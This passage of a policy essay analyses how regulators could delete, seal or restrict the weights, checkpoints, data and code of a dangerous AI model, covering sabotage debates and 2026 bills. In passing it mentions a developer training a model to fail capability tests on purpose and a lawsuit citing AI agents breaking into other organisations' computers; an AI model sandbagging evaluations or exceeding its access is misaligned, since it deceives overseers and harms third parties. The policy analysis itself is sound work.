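One option is to encrypt the weights, destroy every unencrypted copy and divide the key among several custodians. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting secret insights with cryptography that requires several parties to cooperate, and the same technique can protect weights.

A small example shows how to divide a key. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the line y = 7 + 3x passes through it at x = 0. Tarn, a court and a university each receive one other point on the line:

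| Custodian | Point |
|---|---|
| Tarn | (1, 10) |
| The court | (2, 13) |
| The university | (3, 16) |

Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and read the key, 7, where it crosses x = 0. Tarn can't recover the key alone because infinitely many lines pass through its one point. If the university loses its point, the other two custodians can still open the file. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic that prevents anyone from learning anything about the key from a single point.

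Sealing stops Tarn from using the weights, just as deletion does, but it can be reversed. If an appeal court finds that the regulator was wrong, Tarn can get the identical model back. After a deletion, it could only retrain an equivalent one at its own expense. Investigators could also ask the court and the university to open the sealed file on a guarded machine without an internet connection.

But sealed weights could still get out if two custodians conspired, a future government forced them to cooperate, or someone stole the model while investigators had it unsealed. Sealing also shares deletion's main practical weakness, which is that it doesn't work if somebody has kept another copy.

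Destroying the weights is the better choice if:

p × H > q × V

Here p is the chance that the sealed model escapes, and H is the harm it would then do beyond what people could already do with other models. q is the chance that someone will need the weights for a good reason, and V is what they would be worth in that case. Suppose p is 1%, H is $10 billion, q is 20% and V is $100 million. Keeping the weights then has an expected harm of $100 million and an expected benefit of $20 million, so the regulator should destroy them.

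A year later, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability. If this cut H to $500 million, the expected harm would fall to $5 million and keeping the weights would be better. The argument for destroying a dangerous model is therefore strongest soon after someone discovers the danger, which is also when investigators need the weights most. A regulator that is unsure can seal the weights and decide later. Sealing them carries some risk of escape, but it preserves the choice between keeping and destroying them.

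If Tarn can use the surviving recipe to retrain the assistant whenever it likes, destroying the sealed copy does little to protect the public from Tarn. It does protect against a thief who could open the file but couldn't train a model.

### Sabotage as a test case

The debate over sabotaging AI projects also bears on how much damage a developer can repair. In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under it, a country that tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb data centres. Fear of these attacks should deter countries from trying.

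MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that sabotage would probably only delay a determined country. Developers watch a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they would have a good chance of noticing interference. They could then restart the run or return to the last checkpoint saved before the damage. They would lose the training done between the damage and its discovery, and the time needed for repairs.

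By this reasoning, deleting the weights of an unfinished model is a weak form of sabotage, because the developer notices at once and loses only the training since its last checkpoint. Damage that went unnoticed for 20 days would set the developer back at least 20 days. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim that it had, and the United States might then no longer trust its own models for military work. A surviving checkpoint is much less useful to a developer that doesn't know whether it has been tampered with.

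Attacking the hardware would do more damage, but critics doubt that it would stop a project. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck machines, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. AI chips are spread across many sites and owners, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of targets, which neither the United States nor China could do in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

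Epoch AI's estimates suggest that if an attack had destroyed 90% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, the company would still have had more than it probably used to train GPT-4.5. It would have had to stop serving most of its users, and the surviving chips might have been in the wrong places, but it could probably still have trained a large model.

The critics say little about how many months an attack would cost. Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes closest with a 25% chance that threats and attacks like these will slow AI development by at least six months. The figure is the product of three judgements. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would attack seriously enough to cause a six-month delay, and then a 60% chance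 that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

This is mostly a forecast of what governments would do, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how long repairs would take. Delaney mentions a setback of years for the most extreme attack, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that destroyed electronics across the country. MIRI's essay also draws on war games in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides usually continued, but more slowly. The author admits this is a small sample, and players in a game don't have to repair real data centres.

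Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope to delay it for some years, until countries can check on each other and make enforceable agreements. They also argue that attackers could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, and that a country expecting attacks would have to spend money on protection instead of research. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if such protection made AI projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat.

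Both sides accept that sabotage may cause only a delay, but they disagree about whether a delay is enough to change a country's behaviour. They also seem to agree that damage to chips would last longer than damage to a training run. A chip factory takes years to replace, while a developer can copy a file in minutes. MIRI's essay recommends moving the limits to an earlier stage, such as the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that hold large numbers of them.

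This weakens the case for deleting weights to keep a dangerous ability from a leading developer. Sabotage carries the threat of another attack if the project resumes, but a single deletion order carries no such threat unless the regulator has the power to act again and would find out about the rebuild.

### What each holder would lose

The table applies only if every copy of the final weights is gone, which is least likely when the holder is a thief or a government. The costs are rough, and are based on the holder having only what the second column lists.

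| Holder | What it probably still has | What weights-only deletion costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developer | Late checkpoints, data, code, staff and perhaps a better model | Hours of work if it has a late checkpoint, or weeks to months of computing if it has none; the exact model and its value as evidence |
| Small company that trained its own model | Data and code, but perhaps no money for a second run | Possibly the whole business |
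| Small company that fine-tuned another developer's model | The original model and its own examples | Often only hours or days of work |
| Licensee | Saved answers and perhaps its own fine-tuning examples | The model, until it gets a new licence or buys a substitute |
| Thief without a training team | Saved answers and perhaps stolen documents it can't use | Almost everything, until it steals another model |
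| State with strong AI companies | Those companies' files, staff and chips | About as little as a leading developer, and possibly less if it can take over other companies' chips |
| State without them | Saved answers and perhaps a stolen recipe | The ability itself, until it finds a supplier, downloads an equivalent model or builds up its own industry |

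## Should a deletion order also cover data, code and checkpoints?

A deletion order should normally cover late checkpoints, optimizer files and derived models, because the developer could use any of them to restore the model within days. It should also cover unlawfully obtained data, but rarely the whole dataset or the training code, because the developer also needs those for lawful models. A regulator that wants to delay the return of a dangerous ability for longer usually has to restrict what the developer may train, because destroying more files adds little time.

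### The inputs one at a time

If an order spares checkpoints from the last days of post-training, the developer can rebuild the model within hours. Developers lose little lawful work by erasing these checkpoints once a run has ended. The order should also name the optimizer files, since many contain a precise copy of the weights. An inspector can use the run's log to check part of the deletion. If the program saved its state every 100 steps for 50,000 steps, it wrote 500 checkpoints, and the developer should be able to say what happened to each one. But this count can't reveal a copy that an employee made on a private drive.

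Destroying the earlier checkpoints from pre-training stops the developer from using them to rebuild the model in weeks. It also deprives researchers of checkpoints they use to study how abilities develop during training. When the complaint is about data, the regulator should spare any checkpoint saved before training reached the first unlawful example, because destroying it would only slow down a lawful rebuild.

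Without the base model or any earlier checkpoint, the developer has to repeat all of pre-training. But several products may depend on one base model. An order to destroy the base model of OpenAI's o1, for example, would apparently have removed the starting point for o3 and the GPT-5 series too. An inspector has a better chance of detecting the use of a forbidden base model than of most other forbidden inputs. Comparing safety failures, as Chang and colleagues did, could show that a later product came from that base model, provided that someone had tested the deleted model, or another with the same base, before the deletion.

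If the complaint is about stolen records, destroying them removes the only way to regain the unlawful benefit, and almost no lawful work is lost. A program can find exact copies in the developer's storage, but it will probably miss translations, summaries, and training examples that another model wrote from the records. If the complaint is about a dangerous ability, destroying unlawful data usually achieves nothing, because the model probably learned the ability from other text.

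Destroying the whole dataset makes the developer collect and clean its text again. Most of that text is also used to train the developer's other models, including ones nobody has complained about. An inspector can confirm that the main servers no longer hold the dataset, but could more easily miss a list of the sources and their proportions, which is much smaller. Anyone who kept that list could download most of the public text again.

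Some parts of a dataset are much more specific to one skill. Suppose Tarn used 400 reinforcement-learning tasks, set in simulated control systems, to teach its assistant to attack power stations. Destroying these tasks and their graders could delay the return of that skill more than destroying a trillion tokens of web pages, and would do much less damage to Tarn's other work. It would still do some harm, because power companies could use the same simulations to test their defences.

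Destroying the training code and settings would force a developer to write the code again. But the developer uses the same code to train all of its models, so its lawful work would halt too. Compliance would also be nearly impossible to check, because engineers keep copies of code on their own machines, much of it is public software, and the most important settings fit on one page.

Destroying a model's saved answers prevents their use in distilling a new model, but neither the developer nor the inspector can be sure of finding every answer that customers saved. Destroying run logs makes a new run harder to check. Both steps also destroy evidence, and investigators need the logs even to count the checkpoints. Saved conversations also include letters, programs and other work that belongs to customers. If an order covers logs at all, the developer should hand them to the inspector first and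 erase its own copies last.

Derived models can be the quickest way to recover a deleted model, since a compressed copy on a customer's laptop already works. Deleting them may also destroy a lawful product, such as a version a law firm fine-tuned to draft contracts. An order against Tarn doesn't automatically bind the law firm, so Tarn would have to use its licence terms to get the copy deleted, or the regulator would need a separate order. The subtraction check that Horwitz and colleagues used can help an inspector recognise lightly fine-tuned copies.

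No order can delete what the staff know, and an inspector would have nothing to examine. A regulator can at most forbid staff to use that knowledge in certain ways for a set period.

### How much delay each item adds

The table adds more invented times to the earlier ones for Tarn's assistant. It covers the case where Tarn wants the dangerous ability back and no downloadable model is good enough to replace its base model. In each row, everything in the rows above is gone as well.

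| The order also destroys | Quickest surviving route | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final weights | Load the late checkpoint | An afternoon |
| Post-training checkpoints and their optimizer files | Get a compressed copy back from a customer | 2 days |
| Derived models | Repeat post-training on the base model | 2 weeks |
| The base model | Finish pre-training from the last checkpoint, then repeat post-training | 3 weeks |
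| All earlier checkpoints | Retrain from the data | 3 months |
| Datasets, saved answers, tasks and graders | Collect the text and write the tasks again | 5 months |
| Code, settings and logs | Write the programs again from memory and public software | 7 months |

Destroying the earlier checkpoints produces the biggest single increase in delay, from three weeks to three months. Destroying the datasets and code as well adds four more months, but does by far the most harm to Tarn's lawful models.

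Those four months may not protect anyone. In the earlier example, a rival would have the ability two months after the order, so from then on the ability would exist even if Tarn couldn't rebuild the assistant. An order that destroys everything down to the earlier checkpoints would already delay Tarn by more than two months.

If Tarn could download a good base model and repeat its post-training on it in four weeks, destroying its own earlier checkpoints would raise the delay to only four weeks, instead of three months. The regulator would then gain more by removing the 400 tasks that taught the assistant to attack control systems.

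### Restricting what the developer may train

Training inputs are harder to destroy than weights, because they are used for many models and people can copy them, remember them or collect them again. A regulator can avoid these problems by letting the developer keep the inputs but restricting how it uses them.

A ban on retraining has to define the forbidden model. If the order forbids only "the deleted model", Tarn could train an equivalent one with different weights and argue that it is new. Forbidding the old training recipe doesn't help much, because Tarn could change a few settings. When the concern is a dangerous ability, the order should describe the ability and a test for it. For example, the order could prohibit any new Tarn model that breaks into a simulated power station more than once in 100 attempts. An outside tester would have to try hard to bring the ability out, because Tarn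 might train a model to fail at the break-ins on purpose.

A ban is easier to write when the complaint is about data. Tarn may train any model, but not on the stolen records or anything made from them, including the old assistant's answers about diagnosis.

Requiring approval before retraining is milder than a ban. Tarn would submit a list of its data, the computing it plans to use and its tests, and the regulator would examine the model at agreed points during the run. The regulator could then approve a new assistant trained without the 400 tasks. This only works if the regulator employs people who can judge a training plan, because taking a year to answer would in effect ban retraining for that time.

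Approval also requires access to the inputs, and some legislators have already proposed giving the government that access. S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would bar companies from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a government testing programme. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Companies would have to give the Secretary of Energy the code, training data and weights on request, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. The summary doesn't mention destroying any of this material, but a government that had already seen it would know much better what to look for if it later ordered a deletion.

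A regulator can also cap the number of operations a developer may use for training. This is simpler than defining an ability, because inspectors can compare a company's chips and electricity use with what it reports. But the cap has to include the operations that went into the starting checkpoint:

operations counted = operations already in the checkpoint + new operations

A cap on training compute works best together with an order to destroy the checkpoints. Training DeepSeek-V3 from scratch took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, judging by its GPU-hours, so a cap of 10²⁴ would prevent a full rebuild. But if the cap counted only new operations, DeepSeek could stay under it by resuming from a checkpoint 90% of the way through pre-training, which would take about 5 × 10²³ operations, or by repeating post-training on the finished base model, which would take about 6 × 10²¹.

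A cap on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would have stopped Grok 4 but allowed Kimi K2.5, which scored about as high. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, which would block more and more harmless models.

Sealed custody suits inputs that are dangerous but useful, such as Tarn's 400 tasks. Tarn would seal them the same way as the weights, and power companies could then ask to use the simulations for their defences. Sealing the main dataset or the code would be much less practical, because Tarn needs both every day.

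All these orders depend on someone noticing a forbidden training run among a large developer's many others. The regulator could require sworn statements from the engineers who manage the chips, reward employees who report a forbidden run, and ask cloud companies to report large jobs. These measures are imperfect, but an order to erase every copy of a one-page settings file is even harder to enforce.

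### Taking away a head start

American trade-secret law already limits how people may use knowledge that no court can delete. If a company steals a competitor's secret method, a judge can ban the company from using it even after the secret becomes public. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, the ban can continue for a reasonable time "to eliminate commercial advantage that otherwise would be derived from the misappropriation". Lawyers call this a head-start injunction because it takes away the time the company saved through the theft.

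A dispute over tape recorders shows how courts set the length of a ban on using trade secrets. Winston Research had hired engineers from a division of 3M, and in about 14 months it built a recorder as precise as 3M's. 3M asked for a permanent ban on using its secrets, while Winston argued for none. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld a two-year ban, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed to develop a successful machine once the secrets were public. The judges thought a permanent ban would stop engineers from using their own skills, but no ban would let Winston keep its head start.

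The same reasoning could produce a time-limited ban on a model built with unlawful data:

length of ban ≈ time needed to build it lawfully − time needed now

Suppose the stolen medical records made Tarn's assistant good at diagnosis, and a company starting without them would have needed 18 months to get patients' consent, collect records and train a similar model. If Tarn could now do this in six months because the stolen records taught it which kinds of cases matter most, the court could also ban it from selling a diagnosis model for 12 months, the time it saved. Tarn could still retrain its assistant for other work in three months. Unlike the loss from deleting a model, this penalty would depend on how much the theft helped Tarn.

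Estimating how long an honest competitor would have needed is difficult, especially in a field where costs fall so fast. The parties' experts would disagree, and the judge would have to choose between them. But courts have made such estimates for decades, and for large language models, the time by which Chinese companies lag behind American ones would provide some evidence.

Head-start injunctions fit dangerous abilities less well, because an ability to attack power stations doesn't become safe when a second company has it, whereas a stolen tape-recorder design stops being an unfair advantage once everyone can use it. The comparison is still useful because it suggests matching the length of a ban to a period someone can estimate. If the power companies need six weeks to fix their software, the ban should last at least that long. The regulator could then review the ban, and lift it if rivals'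 models already had the ability and Tarn's would add no further danger.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also limits court orders against individual employees. A judge can't stop someone from taking a new job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, "not merely on the information the person knows". A regulator that wanted to stop Tarn's engineers from rebuilding the assistant elsewhere would therefore probably have to restrict that project and leave them free to change employers.

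### What the 2026 proposals would do

Several American proposals from 2026 address dangerous models, but most focus on switching a model off and leave open whether the developer may train it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a July bill on shutdowns, goes furthest toward keeping the model. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take proportionate action after a serious incident. The listed actions are stopping the system from answering, cutting off some or all users, and shutting the system down. The company would have to "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (telemetry is the record of what the system did). The bill also suggests moving essential services to "an earlier version of such technology", so destroying old versions could leave a hospital or power company without a fallback.

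The bill doesn't mention retraining, datasets, code or checkpoints. Its list of actions isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary might try to forbid retraining as another proportionate step. The company could reasonably object that every listed action concerns a system in use. The bill sets no end date for an order. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

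The bill's definition of a covered system could also make a rebuilt model easier to exempt. It includes only systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at current market prices. If a model took $200 million of computing and costs fell 2.5-fold in a year, as they did on average for GPT-2, rebuilding it would cost $80 million. The company could argue that the new model was outside the law, even if it could do everything the old one could. The Secretary could change the definition to prevent this in the annual update that the bill requires.

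California's plan, which Governor Gavin Newsom published in November, would give the state more influence over training. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and a requirement that companies prepare verified shutdown procedures. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. A rebuilt model would therefore face new tests before public release, although the listed recommendations don't mention deletion or a ban on retraining.

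The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap would matter after a deletion if a company used AI agents to replace lost code or departed staff, but it would not stop human engineers from loading a checkpoint. These recommendations are not law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

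Before California published its plan, Anthropic sent Governor Newsom a proposal that comes closer to a retraining ban. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*, independent evaluators would report serious risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model by stopping its release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. Stopping internal use matters because a developer could otherwise train its next model on a withdrawn model's answers.

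"Further work on it" presumably covers resuming from a checkpoint of the same model. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a new training run from the same recipe, which produces different weights. Anthropic also warned that a law only about shutdowns could give false comfort. It had narrower controls in mind, such as stopping one agent or cutting off one customer's access, but the warning applies to retraining too. OpenAI supported shutdown controls in its recommendations, but not court orders to block risky models.

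*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general filed a motion in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The motion, part of a lawsuit Florida brought in June, cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers. An order like this could cover a rebuild from any of the inputs, since it restricts the act of developing a model. But it would let OpenAI keep its existing models and their checkpoints, and OpenAI could argue that restoring a checkpoint doesn't create a "new" model.

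The motion relies partly on OpenAI's statements in favour of regulation. According to the state's lawyers, the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". A judge might not find this persuasive, because supporting a law that binds every company is different from accepting an order that binds only one.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these proposals that explicitly provides for destruction. Sanders and Casar also include systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This would cover a checkpoint from ten steps before the end of training and, depending on what "easily" means, perhaps a base model that needs two weeks of post-training. Their summary doesn't mention datasets or code, and these don't seem to fall under the ban because they are not AI systems.

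According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Bernie Sanders' bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. Customers would break the law by keeping a derived copy, so they would have to delete it even if no regulator knew they had it. An ordinary deletion order wouldn't impose that duty on them, because it binds only the companies it names.

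The bill would also restrict some retraining. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) adds that each system would need federal approval before deployment. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, the pause would cover rebuilding that model, but it would not cover rebuilding DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2.5 unless they had a forbidden trait.

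A company that broke the ban could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Dissolving a company would break up the team that could rebuild its model, but it would also send those engineers to competitors. The prison sentences would probably do more to keep their know-how out of use.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. It and the House shutdown bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Casar has since spoken in favour of a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, which might attract some Republicans but would do less about ordinary retraining.

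### Cost, innovation and speech

The usual objection to destroying inputs is that it does too much damage. Wilf-Townsend already considers model deletion potentially disproportionate, and notes that no statute or regulation deals specifically with it. Destroying shared inputs is harder to justify. If Tarn uses one dataset for ten models and only one of them is dangerous, destroying the dataset also penalises the other nine. Supporters of a broad order can answer that a narrow one may be worthless if Tarn can still recreate the dangerous model in an afternoon. That is a good argument for adding checkpoints and derived models, which are specific to the dangerous model. It is a much weaker argument for adding the dataset and the code, since a retraining ban could prevent the same thing without stopping the other nine models.

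Critics also say that broad bans would stop useful technology. Reason points out that the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have described current models as able to automate AI research, which is one of the six traits the bill forbids. On that reading, the bill would outlaw today's leading models and everything people use them for. Criminal penalties would also apply to reckless violations, so a developer might avoid lawful research that came close to what the bill forbids.

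Sanders and Casar would probably accept much of this disruption, because they want to pause advanced AI anyway. A regulator dealing with one dangerous model could avoid much of it by forbidding one tested ability, setting a date for review and letting the developer continue with other work. The developer would still have to show that each new model lacks the ability, but companies that test their models for dangerous skills already do much of that work.

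Orders about code and know-how can conflict with freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for copying DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas in it.

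A ban on training a certain model has a better chance in court than a ban on describing how to train it. A ban on describing the method may also fail in practice. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A secret training method that hundreds of engineers know would probably be at least as hard to suppress.

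### Files and rivals abroad

A national order could be undermined if Tarn kept a checkpoint on a server in another country, or if a foreign company trained an equivalent model. The first problem is easier to solve, because a court can order a company within its reach to act abroad and punish it at home if it refuses. In a 1991 case about a secret method for making curly fries, a US appeals court upheld an eight-month worldwide ban on the food company McCain, so that it couldn't use its head start in other countries. The House shutdown bill would also let officials investigate outside the United States where the law allows it.

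Such an order would not bind Z.ai or other companies with little business in the United States. Sanders and Casar want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but their summary gives no details. In 2025, MIRI published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous AI development while people kept access to current, safe applications.

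The draft relies on limits to training, so it doesn't require a search of every company's files. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and post-training of more than 10²³. It would allow training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Countries would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

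These limits would make a secret rebuild from data very slow. At 35% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about 19 years to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3. But if someone had kept the base model, the same cluster could repeat the post-training in only about two weeks. The chip limits would do little to slow a rebuild from a surviving base model, so countries would still need to deal with existing checkpoints.

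Better training methods would let a hidden cluster achieve more each year, so MIRI's draft treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. This ban would do more to limit know-how than any deletion order could, because it is meant to stop people from developing the methods. It would raise the speech objection again, since governments would have to decide which ideas researchers may work on. If a country with enough chips refused to join the treaty, its companies could keep training the models that everyone else had given up.
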